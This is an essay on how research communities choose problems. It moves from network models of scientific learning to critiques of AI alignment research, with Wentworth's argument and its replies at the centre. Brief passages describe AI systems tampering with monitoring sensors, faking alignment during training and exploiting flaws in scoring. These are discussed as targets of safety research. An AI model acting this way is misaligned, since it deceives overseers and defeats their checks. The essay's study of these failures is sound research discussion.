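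The philosopher Kevin Zollman used this case to ask whether scientists would sometimes do better if they saw less of each other's work. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) explains his model with a group of doctors. Each can prescribe an old drug, which everyone knows works 50% of the time, or a new drug. In the simplest version, the new drug really works 50.1% of the time, but the doctors know only that the figure is either 50.1% or 49.9%. They start with random degrees of belief that the new drug is better. In every round, each doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug she thinks is better, then updates her belief using her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to. She does this by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. Results from the old drug teach her nothing about the new one,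 so if every doctor goes back to the old drug, the group never finds out that the new one is better.

The two drugs are so similar that luck easily misleads the doctors. The new drug should cure about 501 patients in a batch of a thousand, with a standard deviation of about 16, so roughly one batch in ten will have 480 cures or fewer. A doctor who was 53% confident in the new drug and sees 480 cures becomes 49% confident and stops prescribing it. If all the doctors see every result, an unlucky batch makes them all less confident in the new drug. If they form a ring and each sees only her two neighbours' results, some are likely to keep prescribing the new drug long enough to correct the mistake. Zollman found that the ring took longer to agree than a fully connected group but was more often right.

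Zollman also found that variety lasted longer when scientists began with extreme beliefs, which evidence changes only slowly. But when he combined extreme beliefs with a sparse network, the disagreement never ended and the group failed to learn the truth. Groups benefit from what he calls transient diversity, variety that lasts long enough for people to test the options and then gives way to agreement.

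Rosenstock and colleagues reran the model with many different settings, at least 10,000 times each, and found that small changes can nearly erase the ring's advantage. With six doctors, the advantage falls to about two percentage points if the new drug works 51% of the time, and practically disappears at 53%. A group of 100 doctors hardly benefits from the ring even when the drugs are as similar as in Zollman's version. The ring reached the right answer every time and the fully connected group 99.12% of the time, but the ring needed 1,977 rounds on average and the connected group only 20. Reduced communication helps when the group is small, each batch of evidence is small, and the options are hard to tell apart, but otherwise it mostly wastes time.

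Existential risk research seems to meet these conditions. It is small, its evidence is thin, and people can argue for years about which of two approaches is better. But Rosenstock and colleagues advise against limiting communication even in such cases. A community with little evidence needs all of it, and it does not know how similar its options are, since that is what it is trying to find out. In related models, communication becomes an advantage if researchers regularly try the option they think worse, or if some members are only trying to sway the others. Rosenstock and colleagues would rather researchers spend some effort finding out which option is better, even if their results are worse in the short term. This is probably the better advice for a small field. A funder can pay two teams to keep testing an unpopular idea without stopping anyone from reading the results.

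Pressure to conform is more clearly harmful. In *Conformity in Scientific Networks*, Weatherall and O'Connor give each scientist in a similar model an extra reward for doing the same as their neighbours. This generally makes the group worse at reaching accurate agreement. It can settle permanently on the worse option, and in some networks it splits into lasting camps. Their historical example is Ignaz Semmelweis, who in 1847 made the student doctors at a Vienna clinic wash their hands. Deaths from childbed fever fell sharply from about 10%, but his peers would not adopt the practice even though they had seen his results, so more communication alone would not have been enough.

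*Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* brings many such findings together and argues that sparse networks, errors in communication and people's reluctance to change their habits can all help a group by keeping several solutions available while it decides. *How should we promote transient diversity in science?* (2023) points out that the same mechanisms can also delay agreement on a theory that works. With a short deadline, that delay could be a larger danger than settling too early.

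### Followers and mavericks

Zollman's doctors choose between two options. Weisberg and Muldoon wanted to model a larger search, so they placed scientists on a grid of 101 by 101 squares. Each square represents one way of studying a topic, with its own questions, instruments, methods of analysis and background theories. Its height represents the importance of what a scientist would learn there. Most of the grid is flat and worthless, but it has two hills. The scientists start at random places on the flat ground and can see only nearby squares.

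Weisberg and Muldoon compared three kinds of scientist. Controls ignore everyone else and try to climb whenever they find a slope. Followers prefer squares that someone has already visited, and mavericks avoid them. Groups of ten controls found the tops of both hills in 95 of 100 runs. Groups of ten followers never found both, and groups of 200 did so only 12% of the time. Groups of mavericks did far better than either. Weisberg and Muldoon also reported that a few mavericks made the followers around them more productive, and that a mixed community would therefore be ideal for many topics.

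Unfortunately, this last result, which would mean that a few unconventional researchers can help a whole group of followers, came largely from a programming error. Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) found the error in the code and described it in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*. Under the published rule, a follower moves to a visited square if that square is more important than its own. In the code, it also moved if the square was equally important. A follower alone on flat ground would therefore step back and forth between two squares forever, because the square it had just left was always visited and equally important. The controls were also flawed, because they stood still 98% of the time on flat ground.

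Alexander and colleagues corrected the follower rule and counted the discoveries of followers and mavericks separately. On their own, 100 followers explored 23% of the valuable squares in 1,000 rounds. With 50 mavericks added, the followers explored 21%. The mavericks made discoveries of their own but did not help the followers make any. Alexander and colleagues also found that on more rugged landscapes with many peaks, learning from others helps only in particular circumstances. Whether scientists should divide their labour between followers and mavericks depends on the shape of the landscape, which they may have no way of knowing.

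*Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reproduced Weisberg and Muldoon's results in another programming language, but found that small changes to the rules the simulated scientists follow can make an important difference. Reproducing a program's output shows that it runs as written, but its rules may still differ from the ones its designers intended.

Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, defends the original idea that explorers point the way to fruitful areas and other scientists then work through them thoroughly. Weisberg and Muldoon's model suggests that everyone should explore, a result Thoma attributes to implausible modelling choices. In her own landscape model, the division of labour helps under some conditions. *Better than Best* reports a different simulation that supports variety without needing any mavericks. Groups whose members adopted a randomly chosen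 solution better than their own sometimes outperformed groups whose members always copied the best.

There is still a case for variety, but these models don't show that any particular mix of people is best. The corrected results also suggest that unusual work on existential risk may be worth funding for its own findings, but that funders should not count on it to make other researchers more inventive.

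### Currie's case for a wider search

Adrian Currie, a philosopher of science who worked at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, argues in *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* that research on existential risk needs a wider search than modern science encourages. His definition of creativity starts from a space of all possible solutions to a problem, in which similar solutions lie close together. A cold search works methodically through the solutions near those that people already expect to work, while a hot search jumps to distant ones. The names come from molecules, which move more slowly when they are cold.

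If someone asks what comes after 1, 3, 5, 7, most people say 9 and look no further, which is a cold search. A hot search might turn up 11, since 3, 5, 7 and 11 are primes, or 2, since the decimal expansion of 359/2645 begins 0.13572. Currie borrows this distinction from research on child development by the psychologist Alison Gopnik and others. Younger children usually solve problems less efficiently than adults but do better when the answer follows an unusual pattern.

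Currie measures a community's creativity by how likely its members are, together, to explore a wide space. By this measure, a community of cautious people can be creative if they start far enough apart. If the results of their searches get lost, a community can be uncreative even when its members are adventurous. A hundred researchers who each spend a career on one method are therefore evidence of narrowness only if they all use the same method or closely related ones.

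Currie argues that modern science favours cold searches, partly because of peer review, centralised funding and competition for jobs. He thinks cold searches are efficient and may be the best strategy for most subjects. They are a problem only when a subject needs a different strategy, and he gives four reasons why existential risk is difficult to study.

Most of these catastrophes are unprecedented. Geologists can use traces in rocks to estimate how often asteroids hit and volcanoes erupt, and how they affect the climate, but new technologies have left no such record. Currie also calls the systems involved "wild", because their parts depend heavily on one another and outside shocks disturb them. An extreme solar flare, for instance, would knock out satellites and temporarily remove the ozone layer, but the combined effects of the resulting damage to trade, transport, health and politics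 are much harder to predict.

Researchers also face what Currie calls second-order uncertainty. They do not know how likely a given catastrophe is, or even which catastrophes or research questions should be on their list. Finally, the subject attracts a lot of attention, and the public may overreact to a warning or lose faith in the field after several come to nothing.

Currie concludes that the field should be creative, drawing on many disciplines, using whatever evidence it can find, and tolerating uncertainty, as conservation biology and palaeontology do. Scientists will respond to whatever incentives they have. Currie calls a scientific community "well adapted" when those incentives promote the results that people want, given the difficulties of the subject. By this standard science is badly adapted to existential risk, because it rewards cold searches where the subject needs hot ones.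 He lists possible causes but leaves the remedies mostly to later work.

The argument is persuasive for unknown hazards, because researchers who don't know which dangers belong on the list have good reason to look far from the familiar ones. It is weaker as an argument for spreading effort over many remedies for a hazard that people already understand fairly well. Currie grants that not every existential risk has all four features. Asteroids leave a good record, so it is sensible to look for them with a cold search, such as a methodical survey of the sky. The fourth feature does not clearly call for hot searches either, since a field that worries about losing the public's trust might reasonably publish fewer wild scenarios.

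The lack of precedents also makes it harder to learn from exploration, which weakens the case for exploring. In the two-option example, one trial showed for certain whether the new approach was good. Suppose instead that the trial gives the right verdict only 80% of the time, whether the approach is good or poor. The team will sometimes adopt a poor approach and sometimes reject a good one, so the gain in each later period falls from 0.09 to 0.03, and the trial is worthwhile only if there are at least six periods in all. At 70% accuracy or less, the trial is useless because the team should stay with the known approach whatever the result.

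Currie would probably answer that researchers can learn about events they cannot repeat. Palaeontologists cannot experiment on the Triassic, yet they make progress by speculating, drawing partial analogies and finding ways to connect their hypotheses. For over a century they divided dinosaurs into bird-hipped and lizard-hipped groups. In 2017 a new analysis of dinosaurs' characteristics produced a different family tree, and its critics could not clearly re-establish the old one. This opened up many new hypotheses. This hot search needed no experiment, but palaeontologists do have fossils of what they study. Researchers studying a catastrophe that has never happened have to rely more on models and on analogies with smaller disasters.

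### Can a field be too creative?

Currie admits that his definition does not clearly separate a creative search from a chaotic one. In *Creativity in the social epistemology of science*, Schneider (2020) raises a related doubt about whether the account applies as widely as it should. Schneider draws on remarks made in 2018 by the physicist Carlo Rovelli, who complained that theoretical physicists had become too ready to invent new theories and paid too little attention to what they had already learned from established ones. Such a field looks creative in Currie's sense, since its members keep trying distant solutions, but if Rovelli is right, it is also unhealthy. Schneider concludes that we do not yet understand well how creativity and conservatism affect the health of a science.

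This objection is serious because in fundamental physics, as in existential risk research, experiments can seldom decide between rival theories. When evidence rarely eliminates an idea, a field that welcomes every new one may accumulate ideas without getting any closer to the truth. Currie could reply that distance in his sense depends on what researchers expect, so physicists who all make the same basic assumptions may be searching a smaller area than it seems. But then outsiders would struggle to tell whether a search is hot or cold, which would make the definition less useful to anyone who wants to encourage hot searches.

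A more practical response is to ask how a new idea could turn out to be wrong. The soot hypothesis about nuclear war differed greatly from earlier worries about fallout, but it gave later researchers a lot to examine because it depended on amounts of smoke and effects on the climate. The suggestion that someone might shut down a simulated universe, also on Bostrom's 2002 list, broadened the range of hazards too, but it gives researchers much less to check.

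### What the models leave out

The doctors in Zollman's model know that there are two drugs and what counts as a cure. Researchers on existential risk often don't know what the options are or what would count as a solution. Someone comparing fallout shelter designs in 1955 could have found the best one and still been unprepared for failed harvests. The models describe choosing among known kinds of solution or searching a space whose shape is fixed. They mostly leave out problem-finding, although the most valuable result of exploration may be learning that people have stated the problem wrongly.

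Weisberg and Muldoon also assumed that research takes no effort. In their model, a scientist who visits a square always learns its true value, and scientists on the same topic agree about which discoveries are important. Real researchers need months or years to learn a new subject, and those who disagree about why extinction would be bad could also disagree about how important the same result is.

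In Zollman's model and the two-option example, the success rates never change. This is a poor assumption for AI safety, because a method that works on one generation of AI systems may fail on the next. If new systems changed the rates every two periods, the trial in the example would never be worth running, even if the field had decades left. Rapid change therefore has some of the same effect as a short deadline. But it also weakens the case for the known approach, whose record of succeeding half the time comes from systems that nobody uses any more.

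Research on dangerous technologies can do harm that these models leave out, because they assume a failed trial only wastes time. For example, an experiment meant to prepare for a pandemic could release a pathogen. In such research, exploring more widely raises the chance of an accident as well as a discovery, so some distant options are better left untried.

In these models, the options also tend to be equally easy to judge. Zollman's doctors learn just as quickly from a thousand patients whichever drug works better. But an engineer can test a change to an AI system in an afternoon, while the effect of a treaty or a new institution may take ten years to appear, and people may still disagree about it then. Researchers who follow the evidence as it arrives will tend to choose the approach that gives results sooner, even if the slower one would do more good.

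## Why research moves early to direct technical fixes

Researchers who want quick feedback have a reason to choose engineering over treaties, and to choose engineering problems they can already measure. Critics of existential risk research think this explains much of the field's interest in technical fixes. Some object that researchers try to make the hazard itself safer and neglect everything else that could turn it into a catastrophe. Others agree with working on the hazard but think researchers pick the easy parts.

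### The hazard and what surrounds it

The scheme of hazard, vulnerability and exposure comes from *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (2018) by Liu, Lauta and Maas. In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Cremer and Kemp summarise vulnerability as how and why a hazard could cause harm, and exposure as how and why humanity is in harm's way. People can also work on response, meaning rescue and recovery once harm has begun.

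An extreme solar flare is a good test of the scheme. Currie expects one to kill the roughly half a million people who are in the air at any moment, besides its effects on satellites and the ozone layer. The risk could be divided like this:

| Part of the risk | In a solar flare | Possible work |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The flare itself | None, since nobody can change the sun |
| Exposure | Aircraft in the air, satellites in orbit | Forecasts that let airlines ground their planes |
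| Vulnerability | Trade, transport and hospitals that stop without satellites | Ground-based backups for navigation and communication |
| Response | People cut off from supplies and under stronger sunlight | Stores of spare parts, plans for restoring services |

If a field counted only direct technical mitigation as real work, it would have to give up on solar flares, even though there is plenty of other work to do on them.

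People build AI systems and can change their design, which is a good reason to put more work into the hazard itself than anyone would for solar flares or volcanoes. Reducing vulnerability may also protect people less well when the hazard can plan, because a hostile AI system might look for the weakest power grid.

People decide how many laboratories, banks and weapons to connect to AI systems, how well to defend computer networks, and whether to make sure a hospital could keep running if staff had to switch off its AI systems. Work on these decisions would be useful even if alignment researchers failed, and some of it would help even if they had misunderstood how an AI system would cause harm.

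Few researchers had taken up the scheme by May 2021, when Cremer and Kemp looked up citations on Google Scholar. The 2018 paper by Liu, Lauta and Maas had 24, while Bostrom's papers of 2002 and 2013 had 1,046 between them. Cremer and Kemp call the comparison imperfect, and it exaggerates the gap because Bostrom's papers were older. Bostrom's papers averaged about 39 citations each per year and the 2018 paper about 8, so the gap is roughly fivefold rather than fortyfold. Cremer and Kemp also note that the newer schemes do not define existential risk, which may be one reason why people who need a definition still cite Bostrom.

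### Solving problems and finding them

Two of the three scholars, Liu and Maas, later turned from the parts of a risk to how people choose questions about it. In *Solving for X?* (2021), they suggest that society may need to change the basis of its efforts to govern complex, interconnected challenges. They argue that most strategies for governing AI have aimed at clear, separate problems that were already defined. They accept that such problem-solving may be necessary, but they want to base long-term strategy on problem-finding.

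In the solar flare case, a problem-solver might ask how to shield satellites. A problem-finder would ask what would stop working without them, and might conclude that a cheap backup for a few essential services is worth more than better shielding. The problem-solver could do excellent work and never learn this, because they started by assuming that the satellites must survive.

Liu and Maas write about governance, so the habit they describe isn't limited to engineers. A lawyer who drafts liability rules for self-driving car accidents is also solving a problem that someone else defined. A field could therefore hire many more lawyers and political scientists, and broaden its remedies, without doing any more problem-finding.

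The definition of the problem can also rule out a remedy before anyone has compared it with the others. Cremer and Kemp point out that under Bostrom's definitions, even a billion years of sustainable and equitable life without major technological progress counts as an existential catastrophe. Someone who accepts this will see a permanent halt to technological progress as a disaster to prevent, while someone who cares mainly about avoiding extinction may see it as an option with serious drawbacks.

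Some researchers do look for problems. *Advanced AI governance*, a literature review, lists "problem-clarifying research" as one of three major lines of work in its field. This research maps the technical and other conditions that determine what challenges advanced AI will pose. It doesn't necessarily get a third of the field's people or money, and it is at a disadvantage in competing for them because funders can't easily tell whether it has made progress. Researchers who solve a pre-defined problem can usually show that it is solved, while those who look for problems may end up with a longer list and less confidence than when they started.

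### How measurable work takes over

In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that the field has mostly settled on problems that are easy, whether or not humanity's survival depends on them. He compares the large majority of AI safety researchers to a drunk man who lost his keys in the park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. Wentworth had hoped that the field would settle on a good shared approach and then progress much faster.

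His main explanation is selection. He imagines two newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each get a few months of funding. Alice works on eliciting latent knowledge, which means getting an AI system to reveal what it knows even when people can't check. Bob works on debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can decide who is right. Alice comes to understand why her problem is hard, realises she is getting nowhere, and moves to technical governance. Bob has some small results to show, so he carries on and funders keep paying him, even though nobody can easily measure whether his work has made human survival more likely.

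An example with invented numbers shows how large this effect can be. Suppose 50 people a year start work on a measurable problem and another 50 start on a hard problem where nobody can measure progress. Each year, 80% of the people working on the measurable problem stay, but only 40% of those on the hard one do. The rest leave because they lack results, money or patience.

| Year | On the measurable problem | On the hard problem | Share on the measurable problem |
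|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| 2 | 90 | 70 | 56% |
| 3 | 122 | 78 | 61% |
| 5 | 168 | 82 | 67% |
| Eventually | 250 | 83 | 75% |

Three-quarters of the field ends up working on the measurable problem, even though newcomers always split evenly between it and the hard problem, and nobody thinks it is more important. In reality, newcomers need supervisors, so they may split in proportion to the number of people already working on each problem. In that case, the hard problem's share of the field keeps falling towards zero.

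Researchers would also crowd around the measurable problem if it were the one that mattered more, as Wentworth acknowledges about his own model. So a crowd there is weak evidence of either a mistake or a good choice.

Other pressures favor direct fixes too. Currie notes that funders usually want explicit goals fixed in advance, which makes exploratory research hard to fund. He cites a model by the philosopher Cailin O'Connor in which selection acts on whole laboratories. Currie thinks cold searches will probably spread if new laboratories can copy their methods more easily than those of hot searches. That condition seems likely to hold for measurable problems, because a supervisor can hand a student a benchmark and some code, while a feel for an ill-defined question takes years to pass on.

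People also report a lack of progress less often than progress, even though Alice's months of work would be useful to the next person if she wrote down why she failed. A reader of Wentworth's post recalled that cognitive neuroscientists had wasted a lot of effort repeating studies others had already tried, because nobody had published the null results.

Wentworth thinks selection can act on theories as well as people. He describes a hypothetical head of an AI company who wants to build very powerful AI before anyone else, but also needs a safety strategy and consults two thinkers. One believes that alignment is very difficult and incompatible with a race, while the other's views could just about justify racing. The company adopts the more convenient view as its official model of safety, and its staff eventually learn an even more convenient version. Wentworth makes it fairly obvious whom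 he has in mind.

He adds a psychological explanation, which is harder to check. In his account, a newcomer called Carol notices that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it. She briefly wonders whether anyone could solve the problem without trusting the sensors, sees no way to begin, and turns back to something easier. Afterwards, she might justify this by saying that the easier version will make useful progress, or that future AI systems will solve the rest.

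When one reader asked whether researchers really avoid the hard problems, another replied that researchers used to say openly that the real problems were too hard and that they needed to eat and have friends. A third, who had met 100 to 200 people in AI safety, thought the vast majority were doing comfortable work. These are anecdotes from people who already suspected this. Selection is the better explanation because it could produce the same pattern even if every researcher were honest and brave.

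### The replies of empirical researchers

Leo Gao replied in the comments on Wentworth's post with an analogy from AI research. Many language specialists once dismissed neural networks as shallow pattern-matchers that had nothing to do with real understanding. They were partly right about the networks' faults but wrong to conclude that there was no progress. Gao also guessed that at least 90% of the papers at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, contribute nothing to general AI, which has advanced alarmingly fast anyway. Bad incentives and poor average work therefore don't show that a field is failing.

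Wentworth agreed that most work in any field is bad, but complained that in alignment the most popular work is bad too. Gao replied that this had also been true of AI. Many academics disliked GPT-2, an early language model, and hardly anyone noticed an important paper on how models improve with size at first.

The analogy is good, but people who doubted large language models could eventually use one and see what it did. Alignment may not offer a similar test. If the worry is about AI systems far more capable than people, an alignment method may look successful on every earlier system and then fail when it matters. Gao's example shows that unpopular or unimpressive work can turn out to be important, but it doesn't show how anyone would recognise it in time.

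Another reader objected that much of what Wentworth calls searching under the streetlight is sensible attention to tractability. A problem ten times as important is still the worse choice if researchers are thirty times less likely to make progress on it. The arithmetic is correct, but the comparison only matters if the easier problem has some importance, which Wentworth mostly denies. At the start of the post, he takes the easier work's lack of value for granted and links to arguments elsewhere. The post therefore does more to explain why researchers would do useless work than to show that they are doing it.

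Wentworth judges usefulness by asking whether a piece of work is general enough to remain relevant once researchers have solved the rest of the problem and several things have changed in ways nobody can yet predict. By this test, he rates interpretability above most other work. He thinks 90% of interpretability work is bad, but that the field would plausibly be on track to handle the core problems if there were about ten times as much time as there seems to be. The largest group in Silva's count of safety papers, interpretability and monitoring, therefore includes the kind of work Wentworth objects to least.

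Gao suggested four other useful lines of work:

- model organisms, which are AI systems that researchers deliberately give a suspected fault in order to study it;
- the study of why neural networks sometimes apply what they learn correctly to new cases and sometimes do not;
- reward models, which score an AI system's behaviour, that stay accurate even when the system is trying hard to get a high score;
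- ways for people to oversee AI systems whose work they cannot easily check.

Wentworth called all four "basically useless in practice" for aligning AI much smarter than people, though he allowed that frightening demonstrations might help politically. One reader complained that critics like him repeat the same general objection, often apparently without reading the papers, and said that many empirical researchers are willing to discuss how their work might fail and to change direction. The complaint seems fair, because critics who want researchers to stop choosing problems that are easier to study have to explain what they are missing in terms of their own experiments.

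Theorists do not agree on what the hard parts are. A reader noted that the lists of core problems Wentworth refers to all differ, and that the researcher Paul Christiano once listed 27 disagreements with another theorist. If most of these accounts are wrong, a theorist can waste years on an irrelevant problem. The reader guessed that such persistence had historically done about as much damage as choosing problems because they are easy to work on.

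Wentworth proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical skill of a postdoctoral physicist and letting them form a mostly separate community. He blames the present situation largely on effective altruist student clubs, which he thinks bring in ordinary science undergraduates. Figures from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, cast doubt on this. Only about 20% of its participants in the previous four or so rounds were undergraduates, and about half were working professionals.

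Both sides of this argument mostly discuss what Liu, Lauta and Maas call the hazard. Wentworth wants researchers to work on a harder part of it and pays little attention to the other parts of the risk. He counts Alice as lost to the hard problem when she moves to technical governance, but depending on what she does there, she may now be working on exposure or response, where the work could be just as valuable. Frightening demonstrations, whose political effect he mentions almost as an afterthought, could also lead governments to limit where people use AI systems.

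### The case for starting with concrete work

The first argument for early technical work is that time may be short. A short deadline favours known approaches, as in the example of the team choosing between two options, and a theory that takes thirty years to develop won't help if dangerous systems arrive in five. Wentworth's remark about interpretability suggests that he disagrees with its researchers partly about the deadline. But a short deadline favours measurable work only if that work has some chance of helping with the systems people fear.

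Concrete work can also show what the problem is. Gao describes experiments with model organisms as a way to learn which assumptions a feared failure depends on. For example, researchers might suspect that an AI system could pretend to share its developers' goals during training and pursue different ones later. They can try to produce this behaviour with as little prompting as possible, look for early signs of it in existing systems, and find out which steps of the original argument matter most. Because technical work like this also helps find problems, the proportion of engineers in a field is a poor measure of how much problem-finding it does.

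A more general argument is that useful machines usually come before the theory that explains them. For example, the telescope came before the theory of optics, and the steam engine before thermodynamics. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, made this argument in 2017 after another researcher compared machine learning to alchemy. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly argued that nearly all progress in deep learning had come from experiments, often through crude tricks and intuition, and predicted that progress on alignment would come the same way. For this reason, it expressed doubt about Christiano's later research, which it described as an attempt to solve alignment through mathematical proofs.

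These are good precedents for making something work, but they are less reassuring about safety, because engineers learned to make steam engines safe partly from boilers that exploded. Bostrom argued in 2002 that nobody gets a second attempt after an existential disaster. The precedents still support experiments on failures that are small enough to survive and similar enough to the large ones for people to learn from them. Empirical and theoretical researchers probably disagree most about how similar the small failures are to the large ones.

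### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a pioneer of AI safety, is the usual example of the drawbacks of staying general for too long. It developed and promoted an agenda called agent foundations, which aimed to understand, mostly through mathematics, what it means for any system to have goals, make decisions and reason about a world that it is part of. An answer would apply to any kind of AI, so a change in technology would not make it obsolete, and by Wentworth's test the agenda should count as good work.

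Critics thought that the agenda had become detached from real systems. One thought the alignment community's worst mistake was waiting so long to experiment with machine learning models. Some of the theory assumed unlimited computing power, or a sharp boundary between an agent's decisions and the outside world. Neural networks did not obviously resemble the agents in the theory, and researchers could not tell from the mathematics whether they were getting closer to a safe system.

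Defenders answered that such assumptions are ordinary tools. A standard proof that neural networks can approximate almost any function also assumes unlimited size, and engineers don't reject it for that reason. The defenders added that agent foundations researchers were trying to remove the boundary between agent and world, while most machine learning researchers accepted it. They also argued that people who try to predict what a superintelligent system would do soon return to the same analogies and theorems because nobody has anything better.

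The institute later scaled this research back. It is less clear what success would have brought. One commenter on *What just happened*, a retrospective on AI alignment, wrote that most people do not expect a solution to agent foundations to produce anything nearly as powerful as expected utility theory, which changed the way many people think about decisions.

The case shows that able people can work on a general agenda for years without producing a method that engineers can use, but it does not show that the approach was wrong. The institute was only one organisation, and a researcher it had once supported blamed its difficulties partly on poor organisation, too little engagement with earlier research, and a tendency to listen mainly to its own members. A different team might have done better. The problem may also need more time, and Gao's defence of unimpressive early work applies to theory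 as much as to experiments.

The institute's retreat may have narrowed the field. According to the same researcher, when the institute essentially declared defeat, many people concluded that every approach of this kind was doomed. Similarly, nearly everyone stopped looking for stomach bacteria after a single respected study, Palmer's in 1954, found none. If three independent groups had worked on agent foundations, people could have told more easily whether the approach had failed or only one attempt at it.

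### Research done by AI systems

AI systems can now take over parts of research, and this may push research further towards measurable targets. An automated researcher needs a way to check whether each attempt improved on the last. Benchmarks can score an attempt in minutes, but people still have to judge whether the problem has been stated correctly.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project on a measurable problem and an open-ended project each take ten days. The measurable project needs nine days of coding and running experiments and one day of human judgement, while the open-ended project needs two days of coding and experiments and eight of judgement. If AI makes the coding and experiments ten times faster, the measurable project takes 0.9 + 1 = 1.9 days and the open-ended one takes 0.2 + 8 = 8.2 days. The team can then finish about four measurable projects in the time that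 one open-ended project takes.

Whether automation broadens or narrows research depends on how the team spends the time it saves. Suppose the team used to finish five open-ended and five measurable projects in 100 days. It can now finish the same ten in 50.5 days, which leaves 49.5. If it spends those days on open-ended work, it finishes six more open-ended projects, which brings them to 11 of its 16. If it spends them on measurable work, it finishes 26 more measurable projects, which brings them to 31 of its 36. A team that reports how many papers it produces will be strongly tempted to choose measurable work, so with existing incentives, automation will more likely narrow research.

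In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, AI researcher Richard Ngo raises a related concern about Resolution, a well-funded organisation that plans to automate alignment research. He had hoped it would offer a broad research environment, though he does not think it unreasonable for an organisation to hire people mainly for directions it has already defined. He worries that, given its money and the breadth of its hiring, Resolution might become the rallying point for serious alignment research while keeping a more restrictive intellectual environment.

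Ngo has also become more worried that the plan will greatly advance AI capabilities. This is plausible, because a system that can improve a measured score on a safety problem can probably improve other scores, including those companies use to make their products more powerful.

Some researchers plan to solve the hard problems through automation. People would align today's systems well enough to use them, and those systems would then work on the rest. Wentworth lists this among the justifications people give for working on easier problems. The plan is reasonable only if someone can judge the results. An AI system trained to score well can exploit flaws in the scoring instead of solving the problem, and an open-ended question may have no score at all. Wentworth had called research on oversight useless, but one reader who disagreed pointed out that anyone who hands alignment research to AI systems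 will need some way to oversee them. The value of the automated work would then depend on oversight research.

### Signs of a commitment made too early

Nobody can be sure in advance whether a new understanding of the problem will make a remedy much less useful, but there are signs to look for, some easier to check than others.

One sign that research has moved to technical fixes too early is that its results do not last. Researchers could check this by trying safety methods from two generations of AI systems ago on current ones. If most fail, the field has been learning more about particular systems than about the problem. Researchers could also ask which work would still be useful if the danger were different from the one they expect. For example, training AI systems to obey their users would help much less if the danger were that people gradually lose influence to AI systems that work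 as intended, which some researchers call gradual disempowerment.

Another bad sign is when scores improve but results on an independent check do not. A model might do better every year on a test of honesty while its users catch it making as many false statements as before. AI safety researchers would have trouble noticing this, because nearly all the conference papers in Silva's count rely on automated metrics and hardly any draw on systems in use.

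When people leave a hard problem because someone has shown that an approach cannot work, the field has learned something and may be right to narrow. It has learned very little if they leave because a six-month grant ended without a result. Outsiders can't tell which happened unless the people who leave write down their reasons.

AI alignment theorists already disagree about the problem, since their lists of core difficulties do not match. Engineers need not wait for them to agree, but the disagreement makes it risky to put nearly all the money into one kind of remedy, especially if there is little to fall back on. Work on exposure, vulnerability and response offers some protection if the hazard has been misunderstood.

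Finally, researchers who have committed to an approach for good reasons should be able to say what would change their minds. A team working on debate, for instance, could state in advance how often a human judge would have to side with the wrong AI system before the team gave up on the method.

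## Publication and careers

A researcher who finds a better question still has to publish an answer and earn a living. Suppose a climate scientist on a short contract notices that nobody has studied how grain traders would react to ten years of failed harvests. To build a career on this question, she needs a method that referees accept, a journal that will publish the result, readers who cite it before her contract ends, and a department that will hire her. Some questions are lost at each step, and scientists who expect this may never start on them. Most of the evidence on these losses comes from other sciences, especially biomedicine.

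### Stanford's three causes

The philosopher Kyle Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, notes that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that differed fundamentally from their own and fitted the evidence of the time reasonably well. Some philosophers replied that modern scientific communities are larger and better connected, and so should miss fewer of these theories. Stanford answers that the three largest changes in how scientists organise their work have each made unorthodox theories harder to pursue.

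Science became a profession in the middle of the nineteenth century. Earlier researchers mostly lived on their own wealth, a patron's money or the income from another job. Darwin, for example, was a gentleman amateur, and Mendel was a monk. Patrons sometimes imposed conditions, but few knew enough science to dictate a theory, and different patrons wanted different things. Professional scientists' income depends on whether their colleagues find their work interesting and plausible, so they all face similar pressures.

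The second is peer review, by which Stanford mainly means the review of grant proposals after the Second World War. He also cites two experiments on how reviewers judge finished studies. In 1977 Mahoney found that referees were more likely to recommend a manuscript that agreed with their presumed views, and rated its methods more highly. In 2000 Resch and others gave reviewers fictitious medical studies with equally strong evidence, and the reviewers preferred those that supported conventional treatments. A reviewer may reasonably want more evidence before believing in an unorthodox treatment, but that doesn't justify rating the same methods lower.

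According to Baldwin (2018), journal editors treated referees' reports as optional throughout the nineteenth century and much of the twentieth. The idea that a paper needs them to be legitimate science seems to have arisen in the United States during the Cold War. Compulsory refereeing therefore can't explain much conservatism in research before then.

Stanford's third cause is big science, the move towards large projects and hierarchical laboratories. Junior scientists work on a senior scientist's programme, and the senior scientist has to keep winning grants to pay them. A laboratory head who takes up an unorthodox theory therefore risks her group's jobs as well as her own reputation. At the US National Institutes of Health, the median age at which researchers with a PhD first led a research grant rose from 36 in 1980 to 42 in 2002. Investigators under 40 received over half of the competitive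 awards in 1980 and fewer than 17% in 2003. In a survey at a Texas cancer centre, 31.4% of graduate students and postdocs said they had felt pressure to prove a mentor's hypothesis even when their data did not support it.

These figures show that biomedical researchers become independent later and have less freedom until then, but not that the same people would have chosen bolder questions at 36. Stanford also admits that it is hard to weigh the three changes against improvements such as a more diverse membership. *Two conceptions of the sources of conservatism in scientific research* (2019) examines the possibility that some caution comes from research itself. For instance, an experimenter who doubted every accepted result at once could not interpret her own instruments. Scientists would probably remain somewhat conservative even if nobody reviewed their work.

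### Currie's list

Currie builds on Stanford's argument and lists ten possible causes of conservatism.

| Cause | How it would favour familiar research |
|---|---|
| Peer review of grants and papers | Researchers have to please their peers, and review is slow |
| Centralised funding | Money goes to large, safe projects |
| A single publishing standard | Journals print only some kinds of result, so researchers aim for those |
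| Public attention | The public may overreact or lose faith |
| Crowded job market | Researchers look for the safest bets |
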